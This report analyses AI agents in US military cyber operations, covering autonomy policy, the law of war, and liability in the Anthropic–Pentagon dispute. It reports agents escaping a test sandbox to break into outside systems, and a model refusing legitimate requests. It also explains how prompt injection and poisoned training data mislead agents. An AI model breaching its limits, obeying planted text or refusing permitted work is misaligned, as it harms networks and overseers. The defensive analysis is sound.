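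ECHOTRIBBLE is exempt from these requirements because the directive excludes cyber capabilities. The exclusion may have made sense when most cyber weapons followed their operators' instructions step by step, but it makes less sense for an agent that chooses its own route and targets. The directive's time and area limits are meant to control those same choices in a drone.

Cyber attacks are still subject to the law of war, the approval process and the rules of engagement. When Axios asked about civilian targets, Novotny said the risks come under existing military rules. But the exclusion removes an independent senior review of the autonomy itself. A lawyer may find that a tool can be used lawfully, and a commander may approve a target, without either knowing how often the agent deviates from its route.

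Officials have described Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Defense Department official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also has a separate class for "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which don't need the senior review for some defensive uses. This class would be unnecessary if a person had to approve every engagement. For cyber weapons, the official's claim has no basis in the directive.

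The same official said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. This agrees with military doctrine but does not settle who is to blame after a mistaken attack.

The exclusion of cyber weapons presumably still stands, because the department does not appear to have published the update due by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that update in June and also requires the department to review the directive every year. A Pentagon cyber strategy expected in September does not seem to have appeared either.

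Public debate has mostly been about physical weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum. He warned that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases to American forces. He also worried that enemies might trigger such accidents by manipulating weapons the department had fielded too quickly. An enemy could manipulate a cyber agent in the same way, for example by disguising a hospital's computer as a military one.

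Congress could fill part of the gap. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reports that the Senate's defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Because this wording refers to attacks rather than weapons, it might also cover cyber attacks. But the bill does not specify what that judgement would involve, and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it.

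Deleting the exclusion from the directive might not be enough, because another clause exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, in line with the department's policy on non-lethal weapons. A programme office might argue that an agent which only disables computers qualifies for this exemption, so the new version would have to name cyber agents explicitly. It would also need to replace the "geographic area" within which a weapon must stay, preferably with a list of permitted machines, because two machines in the same room can belong to different networks.

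### A target that shares a network with a hospital

Suppose the enemy brigade's fuel server sits in a town's data centre and shares a network, storage and a login service with the civilian hospital. The attackers could disable only the scheduling program. They could instead take down the shared storage, which would be faster and do damage that is harder to repair, but would also cut the hospital off from its patients' records.

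In an armed conflict, two rules of the law of war are central to this choice. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only military objectives, never civilians or civilian property. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out both rules in detail, but it accepts the two principles as binding.

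The fuel server is a military objective because the brigade depends on it, but the hospital's own computers are not. The shared storage is harder to classify because both the brigade and the hospital use it. Even if its military use makes it a military objective, the rule of proportionality still protects the patients. Hospitals also have special protection. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, extends that protection to the computers and data hospitals depend on.

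States disagree about when the detailed rules on attacks apply to a cyber operation, as professors Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy explain in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025). Legally, an "attack" is an act of violence that attackers can expect to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Some states would count a server that merely stops working as damaged, and others would not. A state that doesn't might treat an operation that causes a 12-hour outage as an ordinary operation and ignore the rules on attacks. But if its planners expected patients to suffer, the operation would meet even the narrow definition.

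Pouw and Pijpers argue that much of this difficulty is older than AI. Lawyers already disagreed about what "excessive" means, and many networks already served both soldiers and civilians. They say that even without AI, people usually take part in planning a cyber operation but have less control over the later stages, such as selecting targets and carrying out the attack. They think AI adds to the problem because its speed and scale can leave people with little or no real involvement. Yet the treaty puts the duty to take precautions on "those who plan and decide upon an attack". If the agent selects a machine during the operation, it is doing some of the work that the treaty assigns to people.

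People can make some of the necessary judgements about the fuel server before launch, but not all of them.

| Judgement | What people can settle before launch | What may change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fuel server a military objective? | Almost all of it, from intelligence | The brigade may move its scheduling elsewhere |
| Is this machine the fuel server? | Its known features | The town may have replaced or renamed machines |
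| How would the attack affect the hospital? | An estimate based on a map of the network | The hospital may have moved another service onto the shared storage |
| Is there a less harmful way to do it? | Disabling the program instead of the storage | The program may have a defence that nobody expected |
| Would the harm be excessive? | The commander's judgement of the planned attack | The harm and the military advantage may both change |

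Leaving the second judgement to the agent is risky even if the agent is rarely wrong. Suppose the hospital has 25 computers on the network, and the agent correctly recognises a hospital computer 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly treats at least one of the 25 as military is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. Even at 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 2.5%. An agent that spreads by copying itself would have to make this judgement on every network it entered. If it could act only on a list of machines that people had identified beforehand, it would not have to classify the hospital's computers, though the list could be wrong or out of date.

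Proportionality is harder to delegate because one side of the comparison, military advantage, depends on facts outside the network. If the brigade withdraws an hour after launch, disabling its fuel server brings little or no military advantage, and harm to patients that the commander had reasonably accepted becomes excessive. The agent might have mapped every machine in the data centre and still have no way to detect that the brigade has left.

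Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Headquarters can call a human operator and tell them to stop. If an AI agent avoids contact during an attack, the commander may learn that the target is no longer military but be unable to stop the agent.

A commander could reduce this problem with limits like those for the depot's defensive agents. The order might name the fuel server as the only target and forbid copying or any change to the shared storage or the login service. The agent could be built to stop if the network no longer matched the map, and to delete itself after 12 hours whether or not it had succeeded. It could also check for a recall signal just before the step that disables the server, since one brief check reveals much less than constant reporting.

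Even with these limits, the agent would not know about the brigade's withdrawal if the recall signal failed to arrive. The commander has to decide beforehand what the agent should do without a signal. If it continues, the attack may harm patients for nothing, but if it stops, the enemy can defeat the attack by cutting the connection. The agent should stop if the network is shared with a hospital. The commander could reasonably let it continue on an isolated network that serves only the brigade, where far fewer civilians could come to harm.

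Lawyers also have to review a new weapon before forces use it, and Pouw and Pijpers question whether such a review is adequate for a system that adapts and may later behave differently. The lawyers' and testers' approval for the fuel server should therefore cover only the version of the agent they reviewed, and should no longer apply if its model changes before the launch.

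## Who secures the AI, and what do its suppliers control?

An intruder who steals a depot clerk's password can reach whatever the clerk can reach. If the intruder instead misleads the service provider's defensive agent, they may gain the agent's access, which could extend to every account on the networks the provider monitors. Security staff therefore have to protect the agent as well as supervise it, but some of what they would need to control belongs to the company that built its model.

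### How an intruder misleads an agent

*Prompt injection* means putting text where an AI system will read it, hoping the system will treat it as an instruction. An agent that investigates the strange login has to read things the intruder wrote, such as file names, emails and text typed into the login box. The intruder could use any of these to tell the agent that the activity is an approved test and that it should close the alert. A human analyst would find such a file name very suspicious, but a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text. Although its makers train it to tell the two apart, it sometimes fails.

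An attacker can also keep trying. If an agent obeys one in 1,000 planted instructions on average, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who plants 1,000 has a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Making the agent ten times more resistant reduces this to about 10%, which is still a high risk for an agent that can disable every account on a base.

An attacker who uses *poisoned training data* acts earlier, altering the examples a system learns from so that it later makes a mistake that suits the attacker. Some alert classifiers, including the one Turcotte and colleagues tested, learn from analysts' past decisions. An intruder might generate harmless but unusual activity from one address for weeks, until analysts have closed so many of the alerts that the classifier learns to ignore that address.

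Katherine Sutton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber policy, told Congress that AI models are vulnerable at every point in their supply chains, from training data to deployment (Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*). The Army can inspect the records its own classifier learns from, but not the data behind a commercial language model trained on a large part of the internet. For that model, it has to rely on the supplier's checks and its own tests. Those tests could miss poisoning that takes effect only when the model reads a particular phrase.

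The two attacks also need different repairs. Staff can stop a prompt injection by halting the agent and removing the planted text, but somebody has to retrain or replace a poisoned model.

### Securing the agent

CISA (2026) released joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026 with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), says that agents increasingly operate in defence and can automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks". The Army's plans for Project Griffin go well beyond that description, because isolating a supply server is not low-risk.

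The agencies sort the risks into five groups, which ExecutiveGov lists. The depot examples below are illustrations.

| Group of risks | What could go wrong at the depot |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent that needs to disable clerks' accounts can also disable administrators' accounts |
| Design and configuration | Staff forget to remove the wide access they gave the agent during a trial |
| Behaviour | The agent closes difficult alerts because its instructions reward a short queue |
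| Structural | One agent's false finding passes to three others, which all act on it |
| Accountability | The log shows that "the security service" isolated the server, but not which agent did it or who approved it |

Narrow permissions are the most important remedy, because they still work after an attacker has fooled the model. The provider could split the job between an agent that reads the intruder's files and emails but cannot change anything, and a second program that can disable only ordinary accounts, at most 20 an hour. The agent would send the second program a short finding in a fixed format, such as an account name and a probability. An intruder who misled the agent might get some clerks locked out or an alert closed, but could not use it to delete a server. However, these limits also restrict what the agents can do against a real attack.

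Each agent also needs its own identity on the network. If an agent isolates a server through the duty officer's account, the log will record the action as the officer's. With separate identities, staff can see which copy of an agent took an action and suspend that copy without stopping the others.

The Army already requires IRON to keep a record of each action. If someone may have misled an agent, investigators also need a record of what it read before it acted, since any planted instruction will be there. The agent must not be able to change these records, or an intruder who controls it could erase the evidence.

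Before an update, testers should repeat the attacks that the old version resisted, because a new model may be better at finding intruders but worse at ignoring their instructions. All this creates work for a cyber force already short of people. Sutton expects AI to take over lower-risk work so that cyber staff can concentrate on specialised skills, but securing the agents is likely to take up some of the time they gain.

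### When agents under test entered real systems

In summer 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, although no intruder had misled them. The best-known case involved OpenAI. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the company was testing a combination of models, including a prototype meant only for internal use, and had tried to confine them to a sandbox. While pursuing a narrow test task, the models found and exploited many previously unknown flaws and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

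Just Security treats this case and similar ones as evidence of misalignment, in which a system does things its developers never authorized, and of failures that arise when several agents work together.

It calls the incidents warning shots that did little harm and that people can learn from. Losing control of an agent ordered to attack a real target could do much more harm. The agent might damage the wrong network, interfere with another American operation or provoke a military confrontation.

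A stronger sandbox might have contained OpenAI's models, but it would not have corrected their judgement. That matters more to an armed force than to a laboratory, because the Army's agents are eventually supposed to work on live networks. There, an agent's permissions may be the only thing that stops it from pursuing its task into someone else's systems.

In October the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, joined CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the document as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for testing AI models.

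*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies advise developers to secure the monitoring tools, keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity and check the containment before restarting an agent. They also advise developers to notify the government and anyone affected. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but say the practices may also suit those that use such agents.

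The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. A successful prompt injection therefore falls outside the definition. This distinction is sensible for finding causes, but if an agent suddenly starts disabling accounts, the depot's staff can't know in the first few minutes whether it has misjudged its task or obeyed an intruder. Either way, they should suspend the agent's identity, save its records and put a person in charge of the alerts it was handling.

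Lieutenant General Eubank said in the same month that none of Army Cyber Command's agents had "strayed". Outsiders cannot tell from his assurance or the voluntary practices how the command would respond if an agent did stray.

### What the supplier decides

A supplier influences what its model refuses to do, who may use it and when a new version replaces it. Most contracts are not public, but a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon has revealed how these decisions work for one company. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats the facts below as undisputed.

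Anthropic limits the commercial version of its model, Claude, by training it to behave as intended, running safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, has a weaker safeguard that records a risk score for each request but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests. It has no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy, which is purely a contract term.

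In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A commercial model could also refuse a military analyst's request to explain how an intruder's program works, because it may look like a request to build one. If the depot's agent refuses such a request at night, part of the investigation doesn't happen. Testers should therefore count refusals of legitimate work as failures when they compare models.

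Once a copy of Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the copy does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. A supplier has much more control when customers use a model on the supplier's own servers, because it can change or withdraw that model.

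The department could keep an approved model for years, but attackers would be using newer ones. Judge Gregory Katsas said at a hearing in May that AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The supplier decides what the next version is like, though the department can choose not to install it.

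Suppliers can also withhold a model. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and the White House was negotiating for access. The NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had the model at that point, but Axios reported that CISA did not. OpenAI was offering governments a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

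American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026 the company's military policy allowed offensive cyber operations, so these were not in dispute.

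The court order and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the appeal, describe the main events of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept, and threatens to exclude it or to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions |
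| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declares the company a supply chain risk and forbids military contractors to do business with it |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth formalises the designation and notifies the company |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 27 August | The San Francisco court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
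| 25 September | The Washington appeals court rules for the department, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also said AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

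Hegseth said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one such operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

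Michael later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two restrictions, but that the department would have had to call the company in real time to request one. If he described the offer correctly, a company employee would have been involved in those operations. The department had good reason to reject that arrangement, because the employee would have been outside the chain of command. With a fixed restriction, however, commanders know the limit before they plan an operation and can choose another tool.

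The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws. The law in the San Francisco case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description because it had no access to deployed models. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

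The Washington case concerned a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas held for the majority that the company's motives did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that even without a kill switch, Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the department can't use models that "remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

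Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in this law means deliberate, deceptive subversion and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the majority's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

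For now the department can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling blocked the wider ban across federal agencies and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The appeal was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take up the appeal, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

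Removing Claude frees the department from two restrictions it did not want, but the department still depends on suppliers. Every company that trains a model shapes what the next version will refuse, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Trust is a reasonable factor in choosing a supplier, but the department would need to test a trusted supplier's model just as thoroughly, because trust doesn't show whether a new model will refuse an order or obey an intruder.

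### Being able to switch

Cyber Command has tried to avoid depending on any one company. Brigadier General Novotny, then its chief AI officer, told Axios in April that the command was building infrastructure that lets operators swap models regardless of who made them. He said this should work even if they wanted "an open-source made-in-China model".

The wider department has also added suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as a step toward using their models on classified systems, according to Just Security. A month later, press reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. If so, the NSA, which is part of the department, was adopting Anthropic's most powerful model while the department as a whole was removing the company's products.

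A downloaded model gives the supplier the least control, because the military can run its own copy for as long as it likes. But the military still doesn't know everything that went into the model's training. Running a Chinese model on an isolated network would stop it from sending data to China, but would not remove a weakness that somebody had trained into it, such as a tendency to overlook a particular group's methods.

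Switching to a new model also requires new tests. The agent's permissions can stay the same, because they belong to its identity on the network, but testers have to check again what the model misses, what it refuses and which planted instructions it follows. If Cyber Command kept three models ready for each of four jobs and replaced every model four times a year, it would need 48 rounds of testing annually. A backup that nobody has tested recently may fail when the command needs it. Because different models often make the same mistakes, a second supplier protects better against a withdrawn product than against an intruder both models miss.

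The command requested $138 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in the 2027 financial year, nearly 28 times the $5 million it requested for 2026, according to The Record's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. These figures are requests, not money Congress has approved. The budget documents mention processing data, identifying malicious activity and responding to threats faster than people can.

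Novotny's successor, Rear Admiral Ronzelle Green, inherits projects scattered across the command. One official told The Record that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing". This makes it harder to replace a model quickly, because someone must first know which agents use it and what those agents can reach. In March the department gave its organisations up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Within hours of finding that a model had been poisoned, it would need to disconnect every agent built on it.

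## Who answers when an AI system causes harm?

Suppose the service provider's agent isolates the depot's supply server at 2:11 on a Sunday morning, a minute after the clerk's account logs in from a new address. The agent estimates a 93% probability of an attack, above the approved 91% threshold for isolating the server, but the clerk is working from a hotel. The operator on watch reaches the clerk by phone and reconnects the server at 3:40. By then the three o'clock truck has left without a gearbox, so a brigade's recovery vehicle spends another week in the workshop.

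The false alarm alone doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake. If the agent's 93% score was accurate, about seven in 100 such isolations will be wrong, and whoever approved the threshold accepted that. But suppose investigators check old alerts and find that only 80% of those the agent scores at 93% were real attacks. Ten days earlier, the provider had installed a new version of the agent's model, which gives higher scores than the old one, and nobody had adjusted the threshold.

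### What each person knew

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on watch | That the agent had isolated the server | How soon the server came back | Retraining, or discipline for neglecting a clear duty |
| Officer who approved the threshold | How the old model's scores matched real attacks | The threshold, and whether it expired with each update | Reprimand or a poor evaluation |
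| Authorising official | The risks that assessors had reported | The conditions for running the agent | Reprimand or removal from the role |
| Commander who put the agent into service | That it could isolate servers by itself | Whether it had that power, and who was on shift | Removal from command |
| Testers | That the new version found more intrusions | Whether the update went ahead | Reprimand, or removal from the work if they are contractors |
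| Supplier | Perhaps that the new version's scores ran higher | The model, and what it told customers about it | Contract penalties or lost business |

The operator is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the shift log, but they had the least control. The agent acted before the operator could read the alert, so the operator is responsible only for the next 89 minutes. If they spent an hour of that time on other urgent requests, the fault may lie with whoever decided how to staff the shift.

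The officer chose a sensible threshold for the old model. The authorising official accepted the risk of running the agent, but perhaps only the version that assessors had examined. In that case, whoever installed the update took a risk that nobody had accepted, and investigators should question that person first.

The testers had the best chance of preventing the mistake, since they could have checked whether a score of 93% still meant a 93% probability. Blaming them is fair only if that check was part of their job. If it was nobody's job, everyone involved may have done what was asked of them. Under the command doctrine described earlier, the commander still answers for the delay and has to assign the check to somebody before the next update.

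*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes a chain of accountability that includes the system's designers, the commanders who set its limits, and the field supervisors who can override it. The paper insists that a system's autonomy exempts none of these people from responsibility. The depot had people in all of these positions, but none of them was clearly responsible for catching the mistake, so the chain also needs a list of who checks what.

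### Discipline and command responsibility

The US military can punish a service member for dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors must show that the person had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. An operator who watched a film instead of responding to an alert could meet this test, but a tester whom nobody had told to check an AI system's scores probably would not.

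Most mistakes lead to milder consequences, such as extra training or a written reprimand. Senior officers can also remove a commander they have lost confidence in, without proving an offence. This fits the idea that commanders answer for results regardless of fault, but it can be unfair if the commander had no practical way to learn about the problem.

*Command responsibility* has a much narrower meaning in international law. It makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets out one version. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I contain related duties. The United States has joined neither treaty, though it recognises command responsibility in its own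 military law and doctrine.

This law does not apply to the supply server, because cutting off one's own deliveries is not a war crime. It would matter if an agent attacking the enemy's fuel server also cut off the town's hospital. Even then, the law fits badly because it concerns crimes by subordinates, and a program cannot form the intent a war crime requires. Prosecutors would instead have to look at what people did, for example whether the commander launched the agent knowing it could not tell the hospital's machines from the brigade's.

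Responsibility depends largely on what the person in charge knew. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI system has recommended. The commander did not build the system and cannot fully audit it. That ignorance is a partial defence the first time the system goes wrong. After receiving several reports of the same mistake, the commander would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

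The Cove suggests that after each AI-derived strike, units record the model, its confidence, the evidence people used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data. A similar record at the depot would show who had known about the inflated scores. That would also give commanders a reason not to keep such records, so they should be compulsory.

### Answering to other countries

A state can be responsible for harm to another state even when no individual is guilty. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, explain the rules through the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army, counts as the state's conduct, whether a soldier or a program carried out the action.

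The rule is harder to apply when a state works through a private group. Article 8 then requires the group to have acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that paying, equipping and organising a group, and even choosing its targets, was not enough to make a state responsible for the group's acts.

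The depot's false alarm harmed no other country. But if the Army's agent had followed the login abroad and disabled the dental practice's computer, the United States could not avoid responsibility by saying that the software made the decision. The other country would still have to show that the action broke an international obligation, and states disagree about which cyber operations break one.

The victim of a cyberattack might get no redress. Nayak and colleagues cite NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but no state has had to answer for the damage.

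Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause making a state responsible for what its autonomous cyber weapons do within the limits it authorised. The state could escape responsibility if it had kept enough human control and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. This exception seems a mistake, because a state should not be better off when its agent goes out of control. Under Article 7 of the existing rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

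### What the supplier owes

The Army's claim against its supplier depends mostly on the contract. The US government's standard terms for commercial products have long excluded liability for consequential damages from defects in products the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. The brigade's lost week would probably count as consequential damage, so the Army might get a corrected model or a partial refund, but not compensation for the week. Contracts for prototypes can have different terms.

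If a soldier were hurt because the recovery vehicle was missing, the Supreme Court's 1950 *Feres* decision would generally stop the soldier from suing the US government. The soldier could try to sue the supplier, which might use the government contractor defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court protected suppliers of military equipment under three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. A company selling a general-purpose AI model would struggle to meet the first condition, because nobody specified how the model should score a login from a hotel.

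The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers for up to a year.

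A supplier would clearly be acting against those policies if it secretly changed the depot's model, but not if it offered a new version that the provider then chose to install. The memorandum would not help the injured soldier either, because it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

### Can a learning system leave nobody to blame?

Some philosophers argue that better contracts and job descriptions cannot solve the whole problem. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A machine's maker passes control to its operator through a manual that describes how the machine will behave. The operator answers for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the maker does if it doesn't.

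A machine that continues to learn after delivery upsets this arrangement because its behaviour comes to depend on what it encounters in use. The maker cannot predict that behaviour or describe it in a manual. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what they do.

His example of a lift in an office tower resembles the depot's case. The lift learns from the building's traffic, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses an important meeting, and the company loses money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. No one could have supervised it in real time either, because software controlling 16 lifts over 90 floors handles too much too quickly for a person to follow.

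This argument is strong for an alert classifier that keeps learning from analysts' decisions. After some months, it may ignore a kind of intrusion that nobody decided it should ignore. The argument is weaker for the supply server, where the agent's behaviour changed because somebody installed an update. An armed force can also stop a system from learning in use and retest it before each change.

An officer who approves a 91% threshold has accepted a known rate of mistakes, and can answer for that rate without being able to predict which login will be the false alarm. Matthias is therefore too quick to dismiss statistics when he writes that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't help to assign responsibility.

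Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not misidentified them, and it has reasons of its own for killing them. He considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers** built the machine to make its own choices, and may have warned the military that it could choose badly.
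- **The commanding officer** ordered its use but did not control which targets it chose.
- **The machine** cannot be meaningfully punished.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. This is partly out of respect for the dead and their families, who are entitled to know who did the killing and why. He concludes that using such machines would be unethical because nobody can fairly take responsibility for the bombing.

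The argument applies most strongly to an attacking agent that chooses its own targets and might harm hospital patients, and much less to the depot's agent. The moral need to hold someone responsible is weaker for a late gearbox than for a death, and the depot's agent made an error rather than pursuing its own aims. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible, and in the depot's case investigators can trace the error to an update.

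He was right in 2007 to expect that human approval would avoid the problem only for a time, because the military reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons to stop asking for approval. The requirement that ECHOTRIBBLE's agents operate with minimal human oversight fits that prediction.

### Responsibility accepted in advance

Wood (2026), writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, defends systems that run with nobody watching. He borrows a distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, people need to be in the policy loop and can stay in control by choosing the place, time, sensors and confidence thresholds beforehand. He compares this to setting a thermostat, which then adjusts the heating automatically.

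One of Wood's examples is a weapon that recognises tanks but may mistake a bulldozer for one. A commander could keep it away from building sites, or use it at night when nobody is working there. If the commander sends it to a busy site anyway, Wood would say they had control and used it badly. On this view, the commander is to blame for negligence, so there is no gap in responsibility.

This fits the supply server well. The threshold is part of the policy loop, and staff can list every machine the agent may touch, which is usually impossible for a soldier choosing a battlefield. Wood cites defensive cyber systems as a case where waiting for a person would defeat their purpose.

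His defence, though, excludes systems that learn in the field, the ones that worried Matthias. It also requires people to know a system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. The officer who set the 91% threshold knew the old model that well, but not the new one. The commander in the earlier example also could not have foreseen that a patch would stop the warehouse scanners.

Wood is more worried about systems that only give advice. He calls a system *will-extending* if it carries out what a person has decided, and *will-offloading* if the person ends up deferring to it. By this test, an agent that isolates servers within firm limits may be under better human control than one whose proposals a tired reviewer checks for 18 seconds each. The evidence on automation bias supports him, and it is a good reason not to assign the most blame to the last person who clicked "approve".

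Burak Oktenli takes a stricter view in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that a system acts without authority if it finishes an action before anyone could stop it, and that the commander then "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". This is true unless someone approved the threshold at which the system acts, in which case that person made the decision, even if they made it weeks earlier.

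Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the AI model to check each action against the commander's authority. Before a serious action, the system would wait a fixed time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. Doing nothing is usually the safer default for a missile, but it lets an intruder continue attacking a network, so somebody also has to answer for the choice to do nothing.

Other writers want a named person to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply to Sparrow that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever a machine does. Military networks already have a similar role, the authorising official, who accepts the risks that assessors have described. This is fairer than accepting responsibility for anything at all. A signature guarantees that somebody will answer for the harm,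 whether or not they could have prevented it.

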